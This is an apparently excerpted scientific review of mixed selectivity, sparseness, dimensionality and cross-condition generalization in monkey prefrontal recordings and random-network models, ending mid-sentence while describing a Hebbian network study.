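Dimensionality is also ambiguous when neural activity lies on a curved surface. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes recordings of more than 100 grid cells, which track a rat's location. Their activity mostly occupied about six linear dimensions, but within these it lay on a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface. A linear readout cannot flatten that surface, so the relevant count for it is the six linear dimensions.

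Even with a fixed estimator, dimensionality may not predict computing ability. *Passing the Message* simulated a chain of network modules that received two input streams. A variance-based measure of dimensionality correlated with the ability to perform nonlinear computations in the first modules, but not deeper in the chain.

### Noise, sparseness and telling conditions apart

A neuron that distinguishes similar inputs can also react to differences that are only noise. Suppose each model neuron receives many inputs with random weights and fires when their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold lets each neuron respond to half of all inputs, and two noisy presentations of the same stimulus produce inputs with a correlation of 0.9, about 86 percent of the neurons active in one presentation will be active in the other. Raising the threshold so that each neuron responds to only a tenth of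 inputs makes the code sparser but reduces this overlap to 69 percent.

Sparser responses also separate different conditions better. If two conditions have inputs that correlate at 0.5, they share about 67 percent of their active neurons when each neuron responds to half of inputs, but only 32 percent when each responds to a tenth. The difference in overlap between the same stimulus and a different condition almost doubles, from 19 to 37 percentage points.

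Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analyzed this trade-off in 2013 for neurons that mix their inputs through random connections. They defined generalization as responding consistently to noisy versions of an input, and discrimination as responding differently to similar inputs. The balance between the two depended on sparseness, or how few inputs each neuron responded to. The best level varied with the task, but in the realistic cases they examined, performance was best when each neuron responded to about a tenth of inputs.

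Calculations and simulations in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* showed that random connections onto a larger population amplified the variability of the incoming stimuli, and more so when the population was sparser. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* added noise to the input of a recurrent network. The number of units showing each kind of selectivity dropped, faster for more complex kinds, and the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity.

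In the sparsest possible code, each neuron responds to a single condition. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the insect brain region that learns odours, explains why this code would serve a fly poorly. A fly has about 2,000 of the relevant cells, so it could represent only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever the one cell for that odour failed to fire.

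The figure of one tenth does not apply to every kind of learning. Barak and colleagues' readouts had to sort inputs into categories. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that sparse activity was best for random categories, where similar inputs may need unrelated answers, while denser activity suited outputs that change smoothly with the input. Dimensionality alone did not determine how well a network learned, because sparseness also affected which functions it learned easily.

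### Why mixing can also make a code more reliable

Mixing can protect against noise as well as amplify it. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) compared codes for stimuli with K features, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. For example, an order-one code has separate neurons for red, blue, square and triangle, while an order-two code has one neuron for red squares, another for blue squares, and so on.

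They measured a code's cost by its energy, the sum of the squared firing rates. Its reliability depends mainly on the smallest distance between the patterns of two stimuli, because noise has to push a pattern at least halfway to its neighbour to cause an error. If each active neuron fires at a rate of 1, then

energy = C(K, O) and smallest squared distance = 2 · C(K − 1, O − 1),

where C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features out of K. Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K. For the same energy, a code with more mixing therefore keeps its stimuli further apart.

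For example, when stimuli vary in shape and colour, a red square in the order-one code activates two neurons, "red" and "square", at an energy of 2. A blue square activates "blue" instead of "red", so the squared distance between the two patterns is also 2. In the order-two code, each combination of shape and colour activates its own neuron, so the squared distance is still 2 but the energy is only 1. Scaling this code up to an energy of 2 increases the squared distance to 4.

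The effect on errors depends on the noise level. Suppose each neuron has independent Gaussian noise and the square root of the total energy is four times the noise's standard deviation. An optimal decoder then errs on about 4.5 percent of trials with the order-one code and 0.7 percent with the order-two code. If the ratio is nine, the decoder makes more than 20,000 times as many errors with the order-one code as with the order-two code. Johnston and colleagues also found differences of several orders of magnitude at that noise level, and similar results with two kinds of Poisson noise.

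This is consistent with the finding that random mixing amplifies noise, because the noise enters at different points. Johnston and colleagues mostly added noise after the mixing, to the responses of the coding neurons, where a larger distance between patterns helps, whereas noise in the inputs passes through the mixing step. When they added input noise that changed a feature only to a neighbouring value, every code made the same number of errors. When input noise could cause larger changes, some of the more mixed codes did worse, although mixing was still better overall in many cases. Which effect dominates in the cortex depends on how much of a neuron's variability comes from its inputs and how much arises in the cell itself.

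Mixing also requires more neurons. With six features of ten values each, the order-one code needs 60 neurons, the order-two code 1,500, and the fully mixed code a million. Even after including the energy needed to keep idle neurons alive, Johnston and colleagues found that some mixing gave the largest distances once the total energy exceeded n²K².

The size of the errors matters too. In the fully mixed code, every wrong stimulus is equally close to the right one in the code, so an orientation of 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for 180 as for 100. When Johnston and colleagues measured the average squared error, codes with less mixing did better at low energy. Letting each neuron respond to a range of similar values reduced this problem, because errors then tended to land near the true value.

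The benefit comes from the distances between activity patterns, so it does not require one neuron per combination. Rotating the whole set of patterns preserves these distances, but afterward almost every neuron may respond to almost every stimulus, more like the varied cells in recordings.

### Generalizing to conditions the readout has never seen

Barak and colleagues used "generalization" to mean handling noisy repeats of a familiar input. Cross-condition generalization is a harder test. It measures how well a readout trained on some conditions classifies the same variable in conditions left out of its training. In an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, a readout learns to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones.

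If the population is additive, the difference between the patterns for A and B is the same under both pairings. For the object, pairing and linear mixed neurons from the table, this difference is (10, 0, 5), and a readout trained on it under one pairing works under the other. A code with one neuron per condition has the maximum dimensionality, but a readout trained under the original pairing performs at chance under the reversed one, because the two neurons that distinguished A from B are now silent.

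The parallelism score measures how similar these differences are by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. When each side of a classification contains several conditions, there are many ways to pair them. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) use the pairing with the highest average cosine.

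The object, pairing and conjunction neurons fall between the two extremes. The difference between A and B is (10, 0, 0) under the original pairing and (10, 0, h) under the reversed one, where h is the conjunction neuron's peak rate. A readout trained under the original pairing uses only the object neuron and works under both. In the other direction, a readout trained on the two reversed patterns, with its boundary halfway between them, depends on h:

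| Peak rate h (spikes/s) | Parallelism score for object | Object readout trained on reversed pairing, tested on original | Distance from nearest pattern to best saccade boundary (spikes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | correct for A and B | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.71 | A falls exactly on the boundary | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.45 | classifies both as B | 2.9 |

All three versions have the maximum dimensionality, because any non-zero h turns the parallelogram into a tetrahedron. With h at 5, the population supports all 16 classifications and its object readout still generalizes in both directions. High dimensionality and generalization are therefore compatible when additive effects are strong and interactions modest, although the saccade readout then tolerates less noise. Bernardi and colleagues reported that prefrontal recordings combined high dimensionality with generalization.

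Keeping the specifics also lets a population represent more than one variable. A population that discarded everything except the object could generalize perfectly, but it could represent only the object. An abstract by Marcus Benna in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) describes how to construct patterns that encode several such variables at once.

Decoding a variable doesn't guarantee that the readout will generalize. With h at 10, a readout trained on all four conditions can classify saccade direction correctly in each of them. A readout trained only on the original pairing learns that A means right and B means left, so it is always wrong under the reversed pairing. The parallelism score is −0.71. Accuracy below chance is therefore informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier to tell from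 brain activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to activity related to the prey the person had chosen. It scored 0.32 for the prey not chosen, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the neurons represented left and right along a reversed direction.

A high parallelism score does not guarantee generalization either. An additive neuron that fires at 5 for A and 10 for B in one context, and at 15 and 20 in another, has a score of 1. But a readout that learns a threshold of 7.5 in the first context will classify both objects as B in the second. The score depends only on the directions of the differences between A and B, while cross-condition generalization also depends on the shift between contexts, the noise, and how the experimenter trains the readout. Studies therefore often report both measures.

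## What recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex show

The best-known evidence for high dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex is the 2013 analysis by Rigotti and colleagues. They reused recordings from Warden and Miller's experiment, in which monkeys saw two objects in a row and then had to recognize or recall the sequence. The data came from two monkeys and covered 237 neurons in area 46, part of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

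The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the other three. With two tasks, this gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials, and the current task served as the context. Many neurons responded to combinations of object, order and task. One fired most when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mainly to objects A and D in second place, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

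### Decoding the task without single-neuron selectivity

A neuron normally counts as selective for the task if its average rate over the 12 recognition conditions differs from its average over the 12 recall conditions. Rigotti and colleagues removed this difference from every neuron and tested whether the population still carried information about which task the monkey was doing. They took each neuron's spike counts from one task and added counts drawn at random from its trials in the other task. This made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between conditions within each task.

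Take two imaginary cells that are silent during recall. During recognition, one fires at 10 spikes per second for object A and 0 for B, and the other does the reverse. After the manipulation, their average rates are:

| Condition | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 10 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 0 | 10 |
| A, recall | 5 | 5 |
| B, recall | 5 | 5 |

Each cell now averages 5 in both tasks, so neither is selective for the task in the usual sense. Together they still distinguish the tasks, because their rates differ in recognition and match in recall. A single linear readout cannot separate the tasks because the totals are equal, which is also why it fails at exclusive-or with additive neurons. A decoder can succeed by first identifying the condition and then looking up which task it belongs to. The added counts also introduce a lot of noise, so the decoder needs many cells.

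Before the manipulation, decoding accuracy for the task and for each object peaked close to 100 percent. Afterwards, accuracy for the task started at chance and rose as the two objects appeared. Nonlinear mixing predicts this rise, because the task signal cannot interact with an object signal until there is an object to remember. Accuracy also improved with the number of neurons. The result was similar when Rigotti and colleagues removed selectivity for the first or second object and decoded that object instead.

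### From eight dimensions to 24

Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality as d = log₂ N_c, where N_c is the number of classifications a linear readout can implement. They used firing rates from the middle 800 milliseconds of each memory delay. The delay after the first object had eight conditions, and d reached 8 as they added neurons to the readout. The delay after the second object had 24 conditions, and d reached 24, so a linear readout could implement essentially all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) classifications.

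The dimensionality of a simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise level stayed below 8. Such neurons can supply eight dimensions in total: one for the task, three for the identity of each of the two objects and one for the offset. The other 16 dimensions require responses to interactions among the task and object variables.

A population in which each neuron responds to only one condition could also reach a dimensionality of 24. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out because the recorded neurons typically responded in many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

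### When the monkeys made mistakes

If a downstream circuit depends on these extra dimensions, the monkeys should make more errors when the dimensions are missing. Rigotti and colleagues could test this only in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. In the 121 neurons with enough error trials, d was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The number of trials differed by less than 4 percent between the two sets, and changes in firing rate, variability or sparseness did not account for the drop.

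A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. Correct and error trials still differed in dimensionality after the team subtracted the additive part of each neuron's response, but the difference almost vanished when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

This ties the errors to nonlinear mixing more closely than a general loss of signal would, but it is still a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that strongly nonlinear neurons are also the most sensitive to influences the experimenter doesn't control. Distraction might therefore disturb the pattern of interactions and also worsen the monkey's memory for the order of the objects, without the disturbed pattern causing the worse memory.

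### Pooled and resampled neurons

The neurons in this analysis came from many sessions and two animals, so Rigotti and colleagues built each activity pattern by combining trials of the same condition from different recordings. Neurons recorded together often vary together from trial to trial, and combining separate recordings removes these correlations. This shared variation can make patterns easier or harder to separate, depending on its direction. The team reports that ignoring the correlations made no appreciable difference to decoding accuracy.

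Pooling data across animals raises a separate problem because it treats the animals as samples of one population. In a visually cued rule task, two monkeys whose performance looked similar had very different arrangements of neural activity patterns for the stimuli in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

To go beyond the 237 recorded neurons, Rigotti and colleagues simulated additional ones by swapping object labels. For example, a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C, respectively. They assumed that the cortex has no preference for any object, so each recorded neuron has counterparts with the same response profile for different objects.

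Relabelling cannot create an interaction in an additive neuron, but it can spread an existing one over more dimensions. For example, it turns a neuron that fires only when B follows A during recognition into 12 neurons, one for each ordered pair of objects, and these alone span 12 dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues checked that resampling did not add artificial dimensions to their data. The estimate of 24 dimensions depends on that check wherever the curve extends past the number of recorded cells. The comparison between correct and error trials depends on it less, because both used the same neurons and procedure.

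### How common mixing is before and after training

Warden and Miller's monkeys already knew both tasks, so recordings from them cannot show whether the mixing came from training. In a 2020 study, Dang and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys before and after training. At first the animals only had to keep their eyes on a central point while two squares or shapes appeared one after the other. Later they learned to report whether the second stimulus matched the first in location, shape or both.

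The team tested whether each neuron's response to the location or shape of the second stimulus depended on whether that stimulus was a match. For location, they tested 1,617 neurons before training and 1,104 different ones afterwards. The table also gives dimensionality, estimated in samples of 200 neurons as the number of components that best predicted trials left out of the fit.

| Variable and period | Nonlinear mixed, before | Nonlinear mixed, after | Dimensionality, before | Dimensionality, after |
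|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, second stimulus | 6.2% | 12.3% | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| Location, following delay | 2.8% | 6.2% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Shape, second stimulus | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Shape, following delay | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The threshold was 5 percent, so most of these shares are about what false positives alone would produce. The clear exception is location during the second stimulus after training. The increase was largest in the mid-dorsal region, where the share of nonlinear mixed cells rose from 8.2 to 21.8 percent. A study that sampled only that region would have found mixing far more common than one that sampled the whole lateral surface.

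Dimensionality follows the same pattern. Eight locations and two match states make 16 conditions. Across these conditions, an additive population can span at most nine dimensions, including the offset. Only the value of 10.3 exceeds that limit.

Training made both mixed-selectivity neurons and neurons selective for a single variable more common, and for shape the single-variable neurons accounted for most of the change. The mixing did not depend on the monkey actively performing the task. After training, the team recorded 247 neurons both during the location task and while the monkey passively watched the same stimuli. Nonlinear mixed cells made up 11.7 percent during the task and 9.3 percent during passive viewing, and the difference was not significant.

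To test whether harder tasks bring more mixing, Dang and colleagues compared the same neurons' responses to identical stimuli in the shape task and in the task that required both shape and location. During the second stimulus, 4.1 percent of neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity in the simpler task and 4.4 percent in the harder one, both at the level expected from false positives. The extra memory demand did not create mixing where there was none, but the comparison reveals little about how such a demand affects existing mixing. In the corresponding comparison for location, mixing was more common, at 18.3 against 14.1 percent, and the difference was also not significant, though the sample was small.

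Equal-sized groups of linear and nonlinear cells carried similar amounts of information about the stimulus and its match status. This is consistent with the theory, because reading out location or match status alone does not require interactions.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Dang and colleagues counted individual neurons that passed a significance test, while Rigotti and colleagues measured what a readout could do with the whole population. A readout can combine many interactions that are each too weak to pass that test. When Dang's team also counted the classifications a readout could implement from their location data, the number rose with training. Decoding of match status with single-neuron selectivity removed also improved. The two sets of recordings look more alike when measured the same way than the percentages suggest.

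The tasks also differed. Warden and Miller's monkeys had to use the same memory in two different ways, and each of the 12 sequences required a different response in recall. Dang's monkeys always applied the same rule, deciding whether two stimuli matched. A task that requires fewer distinctions may need fewer interactions. But this does not explain why location mixed with match status and shape did not, since the shape task was no easier. Rigotti and colleagues found mixed selectivity for pictures of objects, so shapes can't be unsuitable for mixing in general. The neurons that Dang's team sampled encoded location more strongly than shape, so there may have been less shape signal to mix.

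The findings on error trials conflict less than they seem to. Dang's team found no drop in the interaction terms on error trials in the location task, and no drop in dimensionality. But there were few errors, and the comparison of dimensionality used samples of 50 neurons and only four conditions. With four conditions, the dimensionality can be at most four, compared with a maximum of 12 in the recall data.

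The 2022 study by Dang and colleagues has the same problem. In its prefrontal neurons, the average F statistic for the interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. Noise alone produces an F of about 1. After the team matched the number of trials, they could not measure an interaction even on correct trials, so they could not have detected its loss on error trials. They acknowledge this possibility. These null results therefore do not refute the finding of Rigotti and colleagues, but they leave it without a replication in a simpler memory task.

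### Prefrontal and parietal cortex compared

The main purpose of the 2022 study was to compare the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Nonlinear mixed neurons were about twice as common in the prefrontal sample. Prefrontal neurons were also more selective overall, which could have produced the difference, so Dang and colleagues resampled the parietal neurons to match the prefrontal level of selectivity. The gap narrowed to 8.6 percent in the prefrontal cortex against 6.6 percent in the parietal cortex, but remained significant.

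Most of the prefrontal mixing came from neurons that became selective for location only when the second square appeared. Relatively few neurons reversed or shifted their preference. The population's activity patterns for the eight locations lay roughly on a plane. The planes for the first and second squares differed by an average of 17 degrees in prefrontal cortex and 11 degrees in parietal cortex, so the population represented location in much the same way for both squares, despite the interactions in some neurons.

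The interactions also grew within a session. The squares were arranged around a reference location that changed daily, and the monkeys gradually learned where it was. As they did, the average interaction F rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal neurons and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal neurons. Both changes were small but significant in a permutation test. However, mixed selectivity for location and reward appeared in no more neurons than expected by chance.

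*Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* reports a larger difference between the areas. Two monkeys learned to sort six directions of motion into two arbitrary categories. On each trial, they saw a sample, waited, saw a test stimulus, and released a lever if both belonged to the same category. They were correct on 91 and 97 percent of trials. The experimenters analyzed 145 prefrontal neurons, 53 from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), and 66 from the medial intraparietal area (MIP), all selected because they responded to the task.

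In prefrontal cortex, 104 of the 145 neurons distinguished matches from nonmatches, which is an interaction between sample and test category. This share is far higher than any in Dang's recordings, partly because of how the neurons were selected and partly because the monkeys moved a hand only on matches. A neuron that merely drives the hand would therefore also distinguish matches from nonmatches, which seems to explain why 60 of 66 MIP neurons did so. MIP cells that preferred matches fired equally before every lever release, including releases in response to a later stimulus. The corresponding prefrontal cells fired more when the monkey released the lever to report that the first test stimulus was a match, so movement alone does not explain their activity.

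To test cross-condition generalization, the experimenters also trained a linear readout to identify the test category on trials with one sample category, then tested it on trials with the other. Accuracy peaked at 77 percent in LIP and at 54 percent in prefrontal cortex, which was not above chance. LIP therefore represented the test category in roughly the same way whichever sample category the monkey remembered, while the representation in prefrontal cortex changed with the remembered sample. Match signals also appeared earlier in prefrontal cortex than in either parietal area, which fits with the comparison of sample and test taking place there.

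Some of these prefrontal interactions were related to errors, unlike in Dang's results. Neurons with both separate effects and an interaction responded differently when the monkey missed a match, while neurons that signalled only match or nonmatch showed no significant change. This is evidence that neurons combining the match signal with the categories followed the decision more closely than neurons carrying only the match signal. Because both groups have an interaction, the result does not compare nonlinear neurons with additive ones.

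### Fewer dimensions towards the front of the brain

In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues compared six areas, from the visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex, in monkeys that categorized stimuli by shape, motion and colour. They reported that dimensionality fell step by step from sensory to intermediate to frontal areas. If the prefrontal cortex exists to expand dimensionality, it should instead have more dimensions than the areas that supply it. The visual areas followed the details of the stimulus, while the prefrontal cortex mostly represented the current rule and the category of the motion or colour.

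The task plausibly explains this. A monkey that only has to judge whether a movement is upward or downward can ignore its exact direction. If the prefrontal cortex discards differences in exact direction, many stimuli produce nearly the same pattern of activity and dimensionality falls. In the sequence task, by contrast, the monkey had to remember every object and its position. According to Medical Xpress' *As brain extracts meaning from vision, study tracks progression of processing* (2018), prefrontal neurons may adopt whatever dimensionality the current goal requires.

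This explanation is hard to test by comparing experiments, because their dimensionality estimates are not on the same scale. A population can have few dimensions by one estimator and still allow a readout to implement most classifications.

The prefrontal cortex may also influence what the sensory areas represent. In an earlier study, *Cortical information flow during flexible sensorimotor decisions*, Siegel, Buschman and Miller (2015) recorded from six areas at once while monkeys reported either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. After a brief first wave from the visual areas, sustained information about the current task flowed from frontal and parietal cortex back to visual cortex. The context signal was therefore also present outside the cells that later combined it with the stimulus.

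Bernardi and colleagues provide the best evidence that high dimensionality and generalization can occur in the same recordings. Their monkeys learned, for each of four images, whether to hold or release a button and whether a correct response would bring a reward. The rules for all four images changed together from time to time, without any signal. The monkeys could infer the new context from one image and apply it to the others. Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

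Linear readouts could decode many of these splits from prefrontal and hippocampal neurons. Readouts trained to decode context in some conditions also worked in conditions left out of training. In the sequential decisions, by contrast, readouts of test category failed to generalize in prefrontal cortex. The two variables had different roles, though, since context stayed the same for many trials and applied to every image, whereas test category was useful only in comparison with the sample. An area can represent one variable in a general format and another in a format that depends on other variables.

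### Recordings made while the rule is being learned

Most of these studies recorded after training or compared two distant stages. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) instead began recording on the first day that two monkeys saw a new task. A blue or green stimulus appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the task was again an exclusive-or problem. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, but over 25 sessions they increasingly ended unrewarded trials early by looking away.

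The team recorded 376 neurons, with a new sample in each session, and divided the sessions into four stages. For each neuron, they measured selectivity for colour, shape and the exclusive-or combination of the two. They compared the spread of these values with two models. In the random model, each neuron's three selectivities are drawn independently from the same bell-shaped distribution. In the minimal model, neurons respond strongly only to the combination that predicts reward.

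Early recordings fitted the random model, but by the third stage the data had moved significantly towards the minimal one. Decoding of colour and shape became worse with learning, as did decoding of the shapes' width, which had never mattered, while decoding of the exclusive-or combination stayed the same. Average accuracy over all 35 equal splits of the eight conditions fell, and the share of variance along the first principal component rose from 47 to 58 percent. When the monkeys later learned the rule with new stimuli, the new patterns lined up with the old ones along a shared axis.

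These results distinguish nonlinear mixing from dimensionality. A population of neurons that respond only to the exclusive-or combination has entirely nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet its activity patterns differ along only one direction. Learning can therefore lower dimensionality without reducing nonlinear mixing, and we cannot tell which of the two has changed by counting mixed cells.

In this task the exclusive-or combination and the expected reward are the same variable, so a neuron that responds to expected juice looks like one that has computed the rule. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* reanalyzed the recordings and left out the reward period for this reason. Wójcik and colleagues stopped their selectivity analysis before the outcome, but reward expectation can begin earlier. They report that the results also hold in a separate delayed matching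 task.

Dimensionality fell in the exclusive-or task, whereas Dang's team found that it rose for location, possibly because the experiments had different starting points. Dang's untrained monkeys watched stimuli that predicted nothing, while the stimuli in the exclusive-or task predicted reward from the first session. Dimensionality might rise when an animal begins to use a set of stimuli and fall once it has settled on a single rule. Neither experiment followed animals through both stages, so this remains a guess.

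Learning can also involve a simpler change. In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (2026), monkeys judged the direction of motion while the better-rewarded side switched without warning between left and right. At first they took several trials to adjust, but once trained, they changed their bias and reaction times after a single unexpected outcome. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, the activity patterns for sensory evidence and choice lay along curves, and the context shifted these curves. A shift that is the same for every stimulus is purely additive, but it can still bias a decision by moving all the patterns toward one side of the readout's boundary.

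### Sharing parts between tasks

Monkeys that know several tasks could represent a feature separately for each one or reuse the same representation. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, designed three tasks to distinguish these possibilities. The stimuli varied in shape, from a "bunny" to a "tee", and in colour, from red to green. The monkeys reported the category by looking at one of four targets:

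| Task | Feature to judge | Saccade for each category |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | shape | bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | colour | green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | colour | red: upper right; green: lower left |

C1 uses the same judgement as C2 and the same movements as S1. If the brain reuses parts, the colour signal in C1 should resemble the one in C2, although the same colour leads to different movements. The movement signal in C1 should resemble the one in S1, although a different feature determines the movement.

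Tafazoli and colleagues found this kind of sharing. Colour and movement each occupied a subspace, a set of directions in the space of population activity patterns, that was common to the tasks using them. As the monkey performed a task, activity passed from the relevant sensory subspace to the relevant movement subspace. A direction in the population can involve every cell, so the subspaces need not have had separate neurons. Sharing is also compatible with interactions. The link between colour and movement has to change from C1 to C2, and a single linear readout of a purely additive population could not make that change.

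*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* separated signals for the task from signals for the stimulus in the frontal eye fields, a prefrontal region involved in attention and eye movements. Two monkeys performed two attention tasks and one memory task in the same sessions. The tasks came in separate blocks and differed in their displays and in whether the monkey responded with its hand or its eyes, so a signal for the task may partly reflect these differences. The electrodes also measured the combined spikes of several neurons at a time, so neurons with opposite interactions can cancel each other out, as they can in a functional MRI voxel. Such data therefore cannot show how many individual cells have nonlinear mixed selectivity.

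## Whether random connections are enough to produce the recorded mixture

When Wójcik and colleagues first recorded from monkeys facing the exclusive-or task, the neurons' selectivities looked much like random draws. Random wiring would be a simple way to get such a population, because a neuron that receives arbitrary inputs about objects and rules will often respond to some combination of them, even if it has learned nothing. It is less clear whether random wiring produces the amount and kind of mixing seen in recordings.

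### How often a random unit mixes its inputs

Suppose an artificial unit in the reversal task has four inputs, one for each object and one for each pairing. Each weight is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In any condition two of the inputs are on, and the unit switches on if their weights add up to more than zero. Three such units might look like this:

| Weight from A | Weight from B | Weight from original | Weight from reversed | Unit switches on for |
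|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | A under both pairings |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 | A under the original pairing only |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | every condition |

The first unit has pure selectivity, the second has nonlinear mixed selectivity and the third is not selective. These outcomes are equally likely. The four sums can be written as M ± d ± e, where M is their mean, d is half the difference between the object weights and e is half the difference between the pairing weights. If |M| is larger than both |d + e| and |d − e|, the unit responds the same way in every condition. If |M| is smaller than both, the unit follows a single variable, and if |M| lies between them, the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. M, d + e and d − e vary independently and by the same amount, so |M| is equally likely to be the largest, the smallest or the middle one.

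The proportion of mixed units also depends on the output curve. Two in three rectified units, which pass on any positive sum unchanged, are nonlinear mixed. With rectification, even the first unit in the table has an interaction, because it responds to A with 1.2 under the original pairing and 0.3 under the reversed one, but does not respond to B under either. With a smooth output curve, almost every unit has at least a small interaction. A high count of mixed units is therefore weak evidence that a network resembles the cortex. This also applies to the context module of Zeng and colleagues, which has fixed random input weights.

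### Why a network that holds a rule needs mixed units

Mixing is unavoidable in some networks. In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) modelled recurrent networks that store the current rule as an attractor, a pattern of activity that sustains itself until an event pushes the network into another pattern.

For the reversal task, such a network could have one attractor for each pairing. The event that should trigger a switch is the absence of juice after a response that used to earn it. Consider a unit that is active in the "original" pattern and silent in the "reversed" one:

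| Current pattern | Event | What the unit must do next |
|---|---|---|
| original | none | stay active |
| reversed | none | stay silent |
| original | juice missing | fall silent |
| reversed | juice missing | become active |

This is exclusive-or again, which the unit cannot compute from separate signals for the pattern and the event. The two patterns must differ in at least some units, and the problem arises in all of them. Adding other units that respond to combinations of pattern and event solves it.

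A designer could wire in a mixed unit by hand, but one in three random on-off units is mixed, so getting one at random takes three draws on average. Rigotti and colleagues report the same factor for their model, which needed on average only three times as many randomly connected units as a network designed for the task. The number of units needed grew only linearly with the number of events and rule states, provided that each unit responded to a large share of events. By contrast, a network with a separate unit for every combination would need 100 units for ten events and ten rules, and 400 for twenty of each.

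Rigotti and colleagues also built a biologically realistic version, which reproduced several features of recordings from monkeys. The argument shows that some units must mix pattern and event, but not how many. It assumes that the network stores the rule as a stable pattern of activity.

### A random recurrent network and cingulate neurons

A reservoir network can work without stable activity patterns because recent inputs continue to affect its activity for a while. Its recurrent connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights of a linear readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* compared a reservoir of 1,000 units with neurons from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Most of the recordings discussed so far came from the lateral prefrontal cortex instead.

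Two monkeys had to find which of four targets on a touchscreen would give them juice. They tried targets until one produced it, then repeated that choice, usually for three more trials, until a signal marked the start of a new problem. The context was the phase of the problem, search or repetition. The basic version of the network received no input indicating the phase, so it had to carry this information forward from earlier rewards. When trained to search the targets in a fixed circular order, it made suboptimal choices on 0.11 percent of trials, compared with 0.53 and 2.21 percent for the two monkeys.

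The team then applied the same analysis of variance to the units and to 85 neurons with enough trials in every condition. The factors were the phase, the chosen target and the epoch, meaning the part of the trial. The table shows the percentage of units or neurons with each effect:

| Effect | Network without noise | Network with input noise of 1 SD | Cingulate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | 97.5 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
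| Choice | 99.8 | 95.5 | 57.6 |
| Phase × choice | 99.9 | 74.2 | 32.9 |
| Epoch × phase × choice | 99.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

Without noise, nearly every unit was mixed, as expected from a smooth output curve. With noise, the number of units passing each of the seven tests in the analysis had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of neurons passing it. But a correlation can be high even when the counts differ a lot. At this noise level, the network still had more than twice the neurons' share of phase-by-choice interactions.

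More noise reduced that share further. The correlation was significant only with noise between 1 and 4.5 SD, and the network performed poorly throughout that range. The monkeys showed moderate mixing and performed almost perfectly, a combination the network did not reach at any of these noise levels.

The cingulate cortex and the reservoir also differed in the share of units that fired mainly after the first reward of a problem, which is the signal to stop searching. In the cingulate cortex, these made up 12 percent of the feedback-related neurons in one monkey and 24 percent in the other. In the reservoir, they were no more common than chance would predict. A readout still learned to detect the first reward in all 30 simulated networks, so the information was present across the population. The team suggests that learning may have strengthened this signal in the monkeys.

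The time course matched better. In both the network and the neurons, the population pattern changed quickly after events such as the appearance of the targets, and more slowly in between. The two differed most between the touch and the feedback. Some of the resemblance is expected because both received the same sequence of events.

### A test with matched noise

The reservoir's share of mixed units depended so heavily on noise that a fair test has to set the noise from the data. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues did this for Warden and Miller's recordings from the recognition and recall tasks. They counted spikes in the last 900 milliseconds of the second delay. Of the 248 neurons, they kept the 90 that had at least ten trials in each of the 24 conditions and fired at least one spike per second on average. They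 classified a neuron as mixed if a three-way analysis of variance found any significant interaction among the task, the first object and the second object.

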